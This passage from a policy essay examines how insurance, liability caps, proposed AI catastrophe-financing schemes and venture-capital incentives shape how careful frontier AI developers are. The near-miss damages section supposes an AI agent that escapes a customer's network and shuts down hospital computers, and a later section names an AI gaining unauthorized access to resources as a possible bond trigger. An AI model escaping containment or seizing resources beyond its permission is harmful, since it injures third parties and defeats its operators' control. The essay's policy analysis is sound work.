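Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University studied this record in 2025 and concluded that it offered little hope for AI. As CSIS summarizes their work, insurers competed by lowering prices and broadening coverage instead of demanding better security. The insurers set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also reimbursed customers who paid ransoms to hackers, which arguably helped finance further attacks.

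After a breach, some insurers' lawyers sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because written findings could become evidence of negligence. This lowered the expected damages but left the customer less able to prevent the next attack. Trout agrees that this is a serious problem and thinks only changes in the law can fix it, such as rules that require companies to disclose incidents or make them liable regardless of fault.

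Trout is more optimistic about the rest of the record. Some cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and many require basic protections such as two-step login. Cyber insurance is also profitable, so insurers must be estimating their total claims fairly well.

But profit is weak evidence that insurers made anyone safer, because an insurer can make money from careless customers if it charges them enough. The new scanning methods are more encouraging, but they came late, and CSIS concludes that cyber insurers never developed adequate ways to verify their customers' security. Schwarcz and Wolff seem to be right about the market's first two decades. AI insurers could still do better by using the newer methods from the start, especially if governments required developers to report incidents in a standard form, which both Trout and the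 two skeptics support.

### What happens when cover disappears

The spread of AI exclusions could make some companies safer and others more dangerous. The table shows why by giving the chance of the $10 billion accident for the $100 billion company and for a company with only $1 billion, which could not pay the full damages.

| Insurance | Company worth $100 billion | Company worth $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
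| None | 0.5% | 2% |
| Full cover, premium ignores care | 2% | 2% |
| Full cover, premium follows care | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If the rich company loses insurance that didn't depend on its precautions, it must bear its own losses again and becomes more careful. The poor company has so little to lose that it wouldn't spend anything on care on its own. If it loses a policy whose premium depended on how careful it was, it loses its only financial reason to be careful, and the risk rises from 0.5% to 2%.

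The poor company would not buy that policy voluntarily. Without insurance, it expects to lose only $20 million (2% of $1 billion), while care and a fair premium would together cost it about $119 million, so somebody has to make it buy insurance. Texas did this with oil producers, and business customers often refuse to deal with a supplier that has no liability insurance. But the policies those customers ask for usually exclude the worst disasters.

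Even a flat premium, which ignores the company's precautions, can help by discouraging dangerous activity. If the insurer charged the poor company $200 million, the company would drop any project that earned less. Trout thinks this could slow the AI race even if insurers could not tell careful developers from careless ones. But a flat premium would also stop a project worth $150 million that would benefit society if the company took proper care.

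The largest developers resemble the rich company for some accidents and the poor one for others. A developer worth $1.3 trillion could pay for a $20 billion accident itself, so full insurance might make it less careful. In a $10 trillion disaster, its owners would lose their whole investment with or without a $20 billion policy, so the policy would hardly weaken their caution.

The premium would hardly strengthen the developer's incentive to take care either. In the earlier model, such a developer would leave a risk of about 0.08%, and a fair premium for $20 billion of cover would be about $15 million a year. The expected harm to society would be $7.7 billion, roughly 500 times the premium. The insurer would also have far less at stake than the developer's owners. A better-informed insurer, or one outside the competitive race, might still demand precautions that the developer had neglected.

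For now, insurers often know less about AI models than the developers do. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model is good at finding software flaws. The restriction also made the model harder for insurers to examine. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that such restrictions, together with public tests that have become too easy, leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk."

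## Substitutes for insurance when no insurer can cover the loss

In the 1950s, insurers would cover only a fraction of the damage a nuclear accident might do, and electricity companies did not want to build reactors that could bankrupt them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability and assures victims a source of compensation. Lawmakers expected the industry to need this help for about ten years, but Congress has renewed the law repeatedly, most recently until the end of 2065.

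### Who pays for a nuclear accident

Under the Price-Anderson Act, a reactor's owner is liable for all the damage to the public that courts find an accident caused. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also waive most of its legal defenses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explain where the money for damages comes from.

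| Damage from one accident | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | The insurer of the site where it happened |
| Next $15 billion | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor |
| Next $750 million | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides |

The site's own policy costs about $1.5 million a year on average. Owners pay into the shared layer above it only after a reactor somewhere in the country has an accident too large for its own policy, and they then owe the same amount for each reactor. After a $5 billion accident, the site's insurer would pay $500 million and the owners would owe about $47 million per reactor. The law limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so paying the full sum would take nearly two years, or almost seven if the damage reached the cap.

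If losses exceed the cap, Congress must consider further compensation, but the Act does not say where the money would come from. The government has therefore neither promised to pay nor ruled it out.

No American nuclear accident has come close to testing the cap on liability. The costliest, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident, involving three reactors at one site, would be capped at $47.8 billion. If the damage were as large as Fukushima's, nearly half of it would be left to Congress.

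### What the cap is worth to the industry

The cap is a subsidy, because owners would otherwise have to insure against the damage above it or bear that risk themselves. The subsidy's yearly value is the annual chance of an accident whose damage exceeds the cap, multiplied by the average excess. Nobody knows that chance, and estimates of it differ enormously.

In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at up to $33 million per reactor per year, in 2001 dollars. They extrapolated from the premiums insurers charged for the site policies to the damage above the cap. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in that work, which reduced the estimate to about a tenth. In a 2002 article for the Cato Institute, Heyes warned that both figures were unreliable because the method assumes that insurers know the true odds and price accordingly. He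 thought insurers knew the odds no better than anyone else.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* instead used engineering studies to estimate the subsidy in 2008 at about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. Its calculation includes a $500 billion accident that happens about three times in every 100 million years. Multiplying those two figures gives only $15,000 a year, so either more frequent accidents make up most of the $600,000 or one of the figures is wrong. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, full insurance at a fair price would raise the cost of electricity by only about 1%.

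The industry nevertheless says it would not build new reactors without the cap. Both claims could be true, since investors may refuse a small chance of ruin even if its average cost is low. They may also think ruin is more likely than the engineers do.

### Whether shared payments make reactors safer

Heyes argued in the Cato Institute article that the cap makes an owner put less effort into preventing a catastrophe, because the owner would have to pay less for one. An accident would still be extremely expensive for the owner, which would lose its reactor and its reputation. But that loss would be far less than the $100 billion of damage that a worst-case accident could do to others, so safety depends heavily on the regulator.

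Trout (2024) replies in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that a cap need not weaken care if it is higher than the company could pay anyway. That is correct, but the American scheme does not make the owner pay up to the cap. After the $5 billion accident, the owner of the reactor that failed would owe $47 million, the same as the owner of any other reactor. For a company with one reactor, that is about 1% of the damage. Its main financial reason to prevent the accident is therefore to avoid losing the plant rather than to avoid paying victims.

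The shared layer does give every owner a stake in the safety of the other 94 reactors. In 1979 the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its own plants, and owners seem to have acted because they feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against every plant. The blogger Aashish Reddy partly credits the shared payments for the institute, but Congress introduced those payments in 1975 and, as Trout points out, owners created no effective body to regulate themselves until after Three Mile Island. The payments were only $5 million per reactor at the time, so that delay is weak evidence of how owners would respond to a bill of $158 million.

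The institute's inspectors visit plants and spread good practice among them. It normally keeps its findings private, but when one electricity company ignored its warnings, the institute sent its findings to the company's board and the federal regulator. The company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The institute also has some power through insurance, because a mutual that insures plant owners' own property requires its members to belong to the institute. Commercial insurers also send engineers to inspect plants, and base their premiums partly on what the engineers find.

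Trout cites researchers who consider the institute very effective, though its effect is hard to isolate because the federal regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The same researchers think self-regulation worked because plants put pressure on each other, depended on the same fragile public trust and knew that the government would step in if they failed. AI developers also share a reputation, but no accident has yet frightened all of them at once.

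### Terrorism, vaccines and rockets

Governments have protected other industries from losses that insurers would not cover. The effect of this protection on how careful a company is depends on what the company controls and what it pays.

After the September 11 attacks, Congress required American insurers to offer terrorism cover and promised to pay 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible, up to a total of $100 billion a year. The government charges insurers nothing in advance, though it can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on business policies. The lack of an upfront charge probably does little harm to safety, because the owner of an office building can install barriers but has little influence over whether terrorists attack. A frontier developer has far more control over the danger it creates.

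Vaccine makers resemble AI developers more closely, since they design the product that may cause harm. A 1986 law requires people injured by common vaccines to claim from a federal fund before they can sue. Manufacturers finance the fund through a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The tax is the same for careful and careless companies, so it does not reward safer manufacturing, which the drug regulator has to enforce instead. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions whether governments should use public money this way for private technologies that, unlike vaccination, do not clearly provide a public good.

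The 1988 scheme for private space launches preserves more of the incentive. The Federal Aviation Administration estimates the largest loss a launch could plausibly cause to outsiders, and the company must insure against it, up to $500 million. The government may pay the next $1.5 billion (in 1989 dollars) if Congress approves the money, and the company is liable again for anything beyond that. A more dangerous launch requires more insurance, so the company pays something for the risk, although the government charges nothing for its own layer.

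### An expected rescue is a free backstop

These schemes at least establish who pays. A company may also take less care because it expects the government to rescue it, even though nobody has promised to. Trout calls this charity hazard, and thinks it could arise in AI if a disaster would be large enough to force the government to respond and the government believes it cannot do without the industry. The first condition holds until researchers can rule out catastrophes, and the second seems increasingly likely as both American parties come to treat AI as vital to national security.

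How an expected government rescue affects a company's care depends on who is rescued. In the earlier model, a developer worth $1.3 trillion accepts a 0.08% chance of disaster. If its owners thought there was a 50% chance that the government would cover their whole loss, their expected loss from a disaster would fall to $650 billion, and they would accept a risk of about 0.15%. A rescue that kept the company running but left its shareholders with nothing would not have this effect. When the government rescued General Motors in 2009, the old shareholders lost almost everything. But lenders who expect a rescue will charge less interest, which encourages the company to borrow more and leaves its owners with less of their own money at risk.

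The government can also help a company by paying for emergency services or compensating victims. After the *Deepwater Horizon* spill, BP relied on the government's emergency response but apparently repaid most of the cost. Trout adds that an AI disaster might provoke harsh regulation instead of a rescue, and a company that expects this has more reason to be careful.

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private investors and perhaps the government to help finance its computing. She mentioned a federal "backstop" that would make borrowing cheaper. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments, and that the word had muddied the point. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government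 guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that the United States had at least five major developers and that others would replace one that failed.

Friar was talking about loans for data centers, not damages after a disaster. A loan guarantee would still affect how much risk the company takes, because lenders with a guarantee have little reason to restrain it. A rescue remains possible despite the denials, since a government cannot bind itself to let a vital industry collapse. Sacks's reason is more persuasive than a promise, because a company with several close rivals is easier to replace, but it would not apply to a crash that threatened all five developers at once.

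### Damages for near misses

Since the late 2010s and especially after 2023, researchers have proposed several ways to make AI developers pay for risks that insurers will not cover. One is Weil's plan for punitive damages after a near miss, which in its simplest form would award each of n victims

D = p · H / n

where p is the chance that the developer's conduct would have caused a catastrophe and H is the harm the catastrophe would have done.

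Suppose an AI agent escapes from a customer's network and shuts down the computers of four hospitals, doing $5 million of damage to each. The court finds that releasing the agent also carried a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm from that risk is $10 billion, so each hospital would receive a quarter of that, $2.5 billion, on top of its $5 million.

The threat of such damages is weaker if a small accident may never happen. If the chance of one were only 20%, the developer would expect to pay $2 billion, a fifth of the $10 billion expected harm. The court could correct for this by multiplying the damages by five, to $50 billion. But if the chance were 0.5%, the correct damages would be $2 trillion, more than a developer worth $1.3 trillion could pay.

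Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four objections to such punitive damages. They might violate the constitutional right to due process, and small accidents that reveal a catastrophic risk might be hard to find. Courts' estimates of the risk would be erratic, and companies might hire better lawyers instead of improving safety. The constitutional problem is serious, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in this example they are 500 times as large. Even if courts allowed them, a developer could avoid them by preventing the small accidents that trigger them without reducing the catastrophic risk.

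### A state insurer that charges for danger

Trout proposes instead charging developers before anything goes wrong. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would pay the government a fee for each training run, and the government would cover the damages if the model caused a disaster. The fee would be the estimated chance of disaster multiplied by the harm. For a 0.05% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, it would be $5 billion. A developer that persuaded the government it had cut the risk to 0.01% would pay $1 billion, so it would gain from any precaution that achieved this for less than $4 billion.

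The government would need a good estimate of the risk, and the developers, who know most about it, want the estimate to be low. Trout would survey independent experts and developers using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it proves more common than people predicted:

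bonus = log(share who gave the answer / average predicted share)

If 30% of the experts say the risk is above 0.1%, but on average they predicted that 15% would say so, each expert who gave that answer earns a bonus of log 2. The method relies on people's tendency to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. Under its assumptions, an expert who expects most others to answer honestly earns the most by answering honestly too. The government could also remove the conflict of interest by ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

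The best objection is that honest experts can still be wrong. In the 2023 survey mentioned earlier, a tenth of the experts put the chance of an extinction-level event at 25% or more, at least five times the median. Even if the government rewarded honesty, it would not know which of them was right.

The basis of the fee also affects whether it rewards care. The American government once charged nuclear plants for covering part of their liability, and Trout notes that it based the charge on a plant's maximum power output. Once the plant was designed, its owner could not lower the charge by taking more care. Trout suggests tying the AI fee to computing power, which could have the same problem. Such a fee would discourage large training runs, but it would reward better security or longer testing only if the experts could see what each developer was doing and set its fee individually.

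A size threshold can also leave gaps in coverage. Reactors below 100 megawatts owe no shared payments under Price-Anderson, so a proposed plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would need a liability policy of at most $74 million. If a similar rule for AI applied only to training runs above a certain size, a developer could keep its runs just below that size.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research through quadratic financing, which gives the most public money to projects with many private backers. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the private contributions. If five developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $25 million, including $20 million from the government. If one developer gave $5 million alone, the government would add nothing. This rewards developers for cooperating on research that helps all of them, but a single company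 could also obtain the subsidy by posing as several contributors.

### Making rivals pay

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes that when a frontier AI developer cannot pay for all the harm it is responsible for, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. American states similarly make surviving insurers cover the claims of a failed insurer's customers. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a regulator might estimate from its computing power and AI revenue.

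Suppose five developers are worth $1 trillion each, and one causes a $3 trillion disaster. That developer would lose everything, and the other four would owe the remaining $2 trillion, or $500 billion each if their shares were equal. If each developer had a 0.1% chance per year of causing such a disaster, each would face an expected bill of $2 billion a year for its rivals' accidents. Friedman expects developers to respond by monitoring each other, sharing safety tools and perhaps setting up a joint insurer, as many large American law firms have done despite competing for clients.

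The scheme would not directly increase the loss of the developer that caused the disaster, because that developer would be bankrupt anyway. The scheme could make it more careful only through its rivals, and the nuclear industry's slow start suggests that they might do little until after a disaster. Each rival would also prefer to let the others pay for the monitoring. A developer would need access to a rival's secrets to inspect it properly, and competition law might prevent developers from agreeing to slow down.

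Shared liability could make a careful developer less careful. If a rival's $5 trillion disaster could bankrupt all five companies, a developer would have less to gain from protecting its own future. A formula based on computing power and revenue would not help much, because it would reward a company for being small even if it was careless.

### An insurer that developers own

A mutual insurer would collect the money in advance. Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire mutual in Philadelphia in 1752, and according to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, it encouraged builders to use brick and helped improve firefighting equipment. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist propose a mutual for frontier developers that would enforce safety standards and have members review each other's incidents and pool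 their safety research. They argue that courts are a poor substitute because most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

Trout's earlier article explains how a mutual could make developers more careful: they would elect its board and share any savings from preventing accidents. Voting could also help with the unilateralist's curse. If any one of five developers can take a dangerous step alone, the most optimistic of them effectively decides for everyone. A mutual would give the other four a way to object. Trout doubts that developers would form one voluntarily and favors a law requiring catastrophe insurance. A developer could not satisfy the law by setting up an insurer that covered only itself, since the developer would still bear the risk.

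A mutual could cover only a small part of the largest losses. If five developers each paid in $1 billion a year for ten years without a claim, it would have $50 billion, or 0.5% of a $10 trillion loss. Its main value would be as a regulator, but the companies it regulated would control it. They could agree on standards that suited them all, or on expensive ones that kept new competitors out. When American electricity companies set up their inspection institute, most had regional monopolies, so a company that shut down a plant for repairs did not usually lose customers to a rival. AI developers have no such monopolies. Kvist and Dattani helped found AIUC, the AI insurer where Trout works, so all three have a commercial interest in the idea.

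### Selling the risk to investors

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. The investors receive high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Reti and Weil propose the same arrangement for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). A separate legal entity would hold the investors' money in safe assets, so that it would be available even if the developer went bankrupt.

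Reti and Weil assume that investors in the bonds would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand four to six times that amount in addition for bearing the uncertainty. The developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide between $350 million and $500 million of cover, which Reti and Weil think could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

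A developer would pay more if an independent safety index rated it as more dangerous. At the proposed scale, the higher payment would hardly affect its decisions, because doubling a $10 million payment would cost a company worth $1.3 trillion less than 0.001% of its value. The index might matter more if customers, lenders and regulators used it too.

Reti and Weil also have to define the event that triggers a payout. Waiting for a court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to a certain amount of resources, would be faster, but it might not correspond to real harm. The bonds could instead pay when the whole industry's losses passed a set level. That would avoid arguments about blame, but it would let a careless developer share the cost of its failures with other developers.

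The most serious objection is that an AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to crash. Hurricane bonds attract investors partly because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market, but many buyers of AI bonds would lose money on their bonds and their shares at once. Some could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but they would want more interest in return. Reti and Weil suggest that a lack of buyers would be a sign that the danger was greater than developers or regulators assumed. It might equally mean that investors did not know how to estimate the danger.

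### A federal layer above private insurance

Gregory Allen's CSIS report of September 2026 proposes a staged federal backstop as part of a plan to build an American market for AI insurance. Private insurers would pay for losses up to some level, and taxpayers would bear the rest. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) describes a scheme of this kind with three layers. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring smaller losses, and the federal government would cover insurers against rare catastrophes.

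A government backstop could make AI developers more careful by persuading insurers to enter a market they would otherwise avoid. Insurers would have a reason to inspect developers and set standards, at least for the losses they had to pay themselves. But if the government paid everything above $20 billion, insurers would have no financial reason to care whether a disaster cost $100 billion or $10 trillion.

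The effect on the developer depends largely on whether the government charges for its layer and whether it can recover the money afterward. If the government pays the victims and then claims what it can from the developer, the owners could still lose their whole company. If it covers the developer's liability for free, it gives the largest subsidy to the most dangerous work. This is the best objection to Allen's plan, which aims to use insurance to speed up the adoption of AI. A backstop might also be hard to remove. The nuclear industry's was meant to last ten years and has been extended to more than a century.

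To charge properly, the government would need some estimate of the danger. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The exercise would at least force insurers to describe possible disasters in detail and estimate their cost. It would be less useful for estimating how likely those disasters are, since there is no record of AI catastrophes to check the estimates against.

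### No warning, and no survivors

The proposals differ most when no smaller accident comes before a catastrophe, or when the catastrophe leaves nobody alive to collect compensation. The table shows what would give a developer a financial reason to prevent each kind of catastrophe.

| Proposal | $10 trillion disaster without warning | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for near misses | Nothing beyond ordinary liability | Damages, but only if a near miss comes first |
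| State insurer | The fee | The fee, if it counts extinction |
| Shared residual liability | Pressure from rivals, who could lose everything | No added financial reason |
| Mutual insurer | Premiums and members' standards | Standards, but not premiums |
| Catastrophe bonds | A small annual payment | No added financial reason |
| Federal backstop | Any charge for the government's layer | A charge only if the government counts extinction |

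Weil's plan fails if a disaster comes without warning, because no court would have had a chance to act beforehand. The other schemes can still work if someone recognizes the danger in advance. A mutual would not charge for or forbid a failure that its inspectors had never thought of. Shared liability has a small advantage here because rivals would owe the money even if no one had foreseen the disaster, which gives them a reason to look for dangers that no one has identified.

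Neither catastrophe bonds nor a mutual insurer's premiums would account for the risk of extinction, for the same reason that ordinary insurance doesn't. A mutual's safety standards might still reduce that risk.

Weil's damages could reflect the full harm of extinction after a near miss, while Trout's fee could reflect it even if no near miss had occurred. Trout acknowledges that neither a company nor the government could pay for an existential catastrophe, so for that loss the fee is in effect a tax on risk.

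That tax would be very hard to set because it depends on the estimated chance of catastrophe. If extinction counted as a loss of $8,000 trillion, as in the earlier example, a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing it would carry a fee of $8 billion, which the largest developers could afford. If the chance were one in 10,000, the fee would be $800 billion, and no developer could afford to train the model.

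## Venture capital, diversified shareholders and the appetite for large gambles

Liability and insurance mainly change what a company's owners lose when things go wrong. The owners' willingness to gamble depends partly on what else they own. A founder whose whole fortune is in one company has good reason to fear its failure, while an investor with shares in a hundred companies can absorb the loss of any one of them. Several frontier developers grew with money from diversified investors.

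### How a venture fund makes its money

A venture capital fund buys shares in startups, young companies that may grow very quickly. Most of its money comes from large institutions such as pension funds and university endowments. Its managers, called venture capitalists, typically charge 2% of the fund's size each year and keep 20% of the profits. The fund usually has a fixed life of about ten years, so the managers must eventually sell the shares, to a company that buys the startup or on the stock market.

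A few successes determine whether a venture fund does well, a pattern economists call power-law returns. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley 2023) cites the records of one large institution, in which about 6% of venture investments produced about 60% of the returns. The best investment in a successful fund returned about 20 times its cost, and in the very best funds about 70 times. Those top funds also had more investments that lost money than other funds did. The exact percentages come from a single institution, but investors and scholars agree on the pattern.

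A hypothetical startup has two possible plans. The safe plan is certain to return three times the money invested. The bold plan has a 5% chance of returning 100 times the money and otherwise returns nothing, so its average return is five times the money. A fund has invested $10 million, and the founder owns as many shares as the fund.

| | Safe plan | Bold plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 100% | 5% |
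| Value of the fund's shares after success | $30 million | $1 billion |
| Average value of the fund's shares | $30 million | $50 million |
| Certain payment the founder would accept instead | $30 million | $2.5 million |

The last row uses a formula from Broughman and Wansley's model, in which satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, so a founder needs four times the money to be twice as satisfied. A founder with no other wealth would give up the bold plan for a certain $2.5 million. Some founders would take more risk than that, but most people would find it hard to give up a certain $30 million for a plan with a 95% chance of paying them nothing.

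The fund can accept those odds because it has other startups. If it owns 20 that all follow the bold plan, and they succeed or fail independently, it has a 64% chance of at least one success, which would earn it more than 20 safe plans. It also has a 36% chance of losing everything, but the institutions that invest in it usually invest in many other funds too. Across 100 such startups, the chance of doing worse than with safe plans is only about 12%.

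The managers' pay can lead them to take bigger gambles than their investors would like, because they share in profits but not in losses. Suppose the bold plan's chance of success were only 2.5%. Twenty bold plans would then return $500 million on average, less than the $600 million from 20 safe ones. But the managers' share of the profits would average $84 million with the bold plans and $80 million with the safe ones. They might still choose the safe plans, because there would be a 60% chance that all 20 bold plans would fail, and managers who lost the whole fund would struggle to raise another.

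### How investors persuade founders to gamble

Scholars long saw venture capitalists as a restraining influence. William Sahlman in 1990 and Ronald Gilson in 2003 described investors who knew less about a startup than its founders and worried that the founders would exaggerate its prospects or waste the money. The investors therefore invested in stages, took seats on the board and replaced founders who performed badly. Both noticed that founders' shares resembled options and could encourage too much risk, but they expected close monitoring to prevent it.

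Broughman and Wansley think this view gets risk backward, because investors want more risk and founders need persuading. One tool is preferred shares, which usually let investors take their money back before the founder receives anything. In Broughman and Wansley's example, a startup raises $20 million and has four equally likely outcomes under each plan.

| | Possible sale prices | Average price | What remains after investors take back $20 million |
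|---|---|---|---|
| Safer plan | $12m, $20m, $25m, $75m | $33m | $0, $0, $5m, $55m |
| Riskier plan | $0, $0, $50m, $150m | $50m | $0, $0, $30m, $130m |

If everyone held ordinary shares, the founder in this example would choose the safer plan, because it always pays something. If the investors hold preferred shares instead, they take all the proceeds in the safer plan's two worst cases. Both plans then leave the founder with nothing half the time, but the riskier one pays more the other half, so the founder chooses it.

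This makes the founder's position riskier, so the investors have to offer something in return. Broughman and Wansley describe an unwritten bargain in which founders take large risks and investors give them control, early cash and a soft landing if the company fails. Founders get the early cash by selling some of their shares before the company is sold or listed. In the example, the founder might sell $2 million of shares at a fair price if the first stage goes well. The founder's average payout stays at $30 million, but the lower risk makes the deal worth about $2.5 million more to them.

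A soft landing might be a job at a company that hires the failed startup's staff, or money for the founder's next startup. Investors can't write most of these promises into a contract, so they build a reputation for keeping them. They rarely sue founders or criticize them in public, and some announce that they will never replace a founder.

Investors have given up some control over startups. Venture capitalists controlled 37% of boards after a startup's first major funding round in 2002, but only 10% in 2017. A study from the mid-1990s found that 40% of founding chief executives lost the job within 40 months. Among startups that first raised venture capital between 2004 and 2014, investors replaced only about 15% of founders within four years.

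Broughman and Wansley's examples of gambles include Uber, Airbnb and Aereo. Uber and Airbnb expanded in places where their services broke, or arguably broke, local rules, and tried to become too popular to ban. At the close of their first days of trading, Uber was worth about $76 billion and Airbnb about $101 billion. Aereo's service, which let customers watch broadcast television online, was also legally doubtful. The company lost at the Supreme Court in June 2014 and was bankrupt by November. A fund that had backed all three would have done extremely well despite Aereo's failure.

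Zenefits, an insurance startup, planned to hire 20 sales staff by the end of 2014, until a venture capitalist on its board said the target should be five times higher. The company let people without licenses sell insurance. Its founder sold $10 million of shares months before reporters revealed that he had created software to help staff skip required training. The board allowed the sale, but it may not have known about the software at the time.

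Good Technology, a security software company, turned down an offer of $825 million in 2015 because its board hoped for more from a stock market listing. Six months later it sold for $425 million, and ordinary shareholders received $40 million of that. They sued, and the case settled for $52 million.

The best-known scandals fit the theory less well. WeWork's founder took out $700 million through share sales and loans before the office-rental company abandoned its plan to go public. The investors in FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, took no board seats and did not notice that it was stealing billions of dollars from its customers. In both cases investors failed to watch a founder, but they did not necessarily persuade him to gamble. Investors do sometimes intervene. In 2017, after Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick had resigned as chief executive, Benchmark sued to remove him from the board,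 but the lawsuit made some other founders wary of taking Benchmark's money.

Fierce competition to invest in the best startups could also explain why investors monitor less. But the economists Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda asked why investors would not compete by paying more for their shares instead. Broughman and Wansley answer that a higher price leaves the founder owning more of a risky company, and a worried founder wants less risk. This is plausible, but they cannot observe what investors tell founders in private, and they chose famous cases. There is strong evidence that investors have loosened their control, but only suggestive evidence that they did so to encourage gambling.

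Founders and investors agree to this bargain, but other people bear some of the risk. Employees often accept shares as part of their pay, and Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Have Venture Capitalists Become So Founder-Friendly?* notes that they have fewer ways to reduce their exposure than a startup's earliest investors. Outsiders who might be injured have no say in the bargain. Broughman and Wansley add that some harms will appear only after the investors have sold their shares, and that the company will be unable to compensate the victims of other harms.

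### From large gains to catastrophe

Investors who want enormous gains still want to avoid disasters, which would cost them their investment. But under limited liability, a fund that invests $10 million in a startup loses the same amount whether the startup closes or does $1 trillion of harm. Every shareholder has this protection. Venture capital also provides a way to overcome the founder's fear of losing everything, which might otherwise have made the company more careful.

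The table estimates the size of this effect using the earlier bet, in which the owners of a $200 billion company could gain $10 billion or lose everything, and a catastrophe would cost society $5 trillion. It shows the highest chance of catastrophe at which each party would still take the bet, using the square-root formula for a founder whose whole fortune began as shares in the company.

| Who decides | Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe |
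|---|---|
| Diversified venture fund | 4.8% |
| Founder who has sold half the shares for cash | 4.1% |
| Founder who has sold a tenth | 3.2% |
| Founder who has sold none | 2.4% |
| Society as a whole | 0.2% |

The founder who has sold no shares accepts only half as much danger as the fund, but still 12 times as much as society should. Selling some shares early removes much of that caution. A founder who was more afraid of loss, or who cared about the victims, would accept less danger, but fear of losing a fortune does not restrain a founder as well as having to pay for the harm would.

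### Which precautions cost investors money

Whether a fund supports a precaution depends partly on when the disaster would happen. Take the startup whose bold plan has a 5% chance of making the fund's shares worth $1 billion. Suppose a safety measure would remove a 0.1% chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm, saving society $1 billion on average. The measure would also reduce the fund's winnings to $990 million if the startup succeeds, costing the fund $500,000 on average.

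If the disaster would have ruined a startup that was otherwise about to succeed, the measure raises the chance of success from 5% to 5.1% and leaves the fund about $500,000 better off. If the disaster would have struck only when the startup was failing anyway, the measure leaves the fund $500,000 worse off, even though the harm to society is the same.

Investors therefore have good reason to support precautions that protect a successful company. For a frontier developer, the clearest example is security against theft, since a thief who copies a model gets both its commercial value and its dangerous abilities. Testing that catches faults before customers do is also good for business. A developer loses few sales by refusing to help someone make a weapon, unless the safeguard also blocks many harmless requests.

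The main conflict is over precautions that slow a developer down or limit what it can sell, such as delaying a release, deciding not to train a more capable model, or limiting the use of AI to speed up research. If a delay cut the startup's chance of success from 5% to 4.5%, it would cost the fund $5 million on average, half of what it invested. The cost would be much lower in a market where the third-best product also made good money. How much investors resist caution therefore depends heavily on whether they expect a few companies to take most of the profits.

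### When the startup is worth $1 trillion

Part of the venture capital model no longer applies to the largest developers. A company worth $1.3 trillion, like Anthropic, can hardly return 100 times a new investor's money, because its shares would have to be worth $130 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output.

Early investors in a successful developer also have more to lose than they once did. Suppose a fund put $10 million into each of 20 startups, and one stake is now worth $1 billion while the others are worthless. The fund is no longer diversified, and its managers would lose a $160 million share of the profits if that company failed. They may want to sell the stake or have the company take fewer risks. Preferred shares also normally convert into common shares when a company goes public, which removes the incentive they gave the founder to gamble.

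But a high valuation does not always mean that shareholders want safety. A company might be worth $1.3 trillion because investors are almost sure of its future profits, or because they see a 10% chance that it will be worth $13 trillion and a 90% chance that it will be worth nothing. In the second case, a precaution that lowered the chance of success from 10% to 9% would cost shareholders $130 billion. Anthropic is worth about 19 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so investors are clearly paying for growth, though probably not for such an extreme gamble. Newer developers still have a startup's payoff, and a large developer that fell far behind its rivals could end up with a similar one.

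### Shareholders who own the whole market

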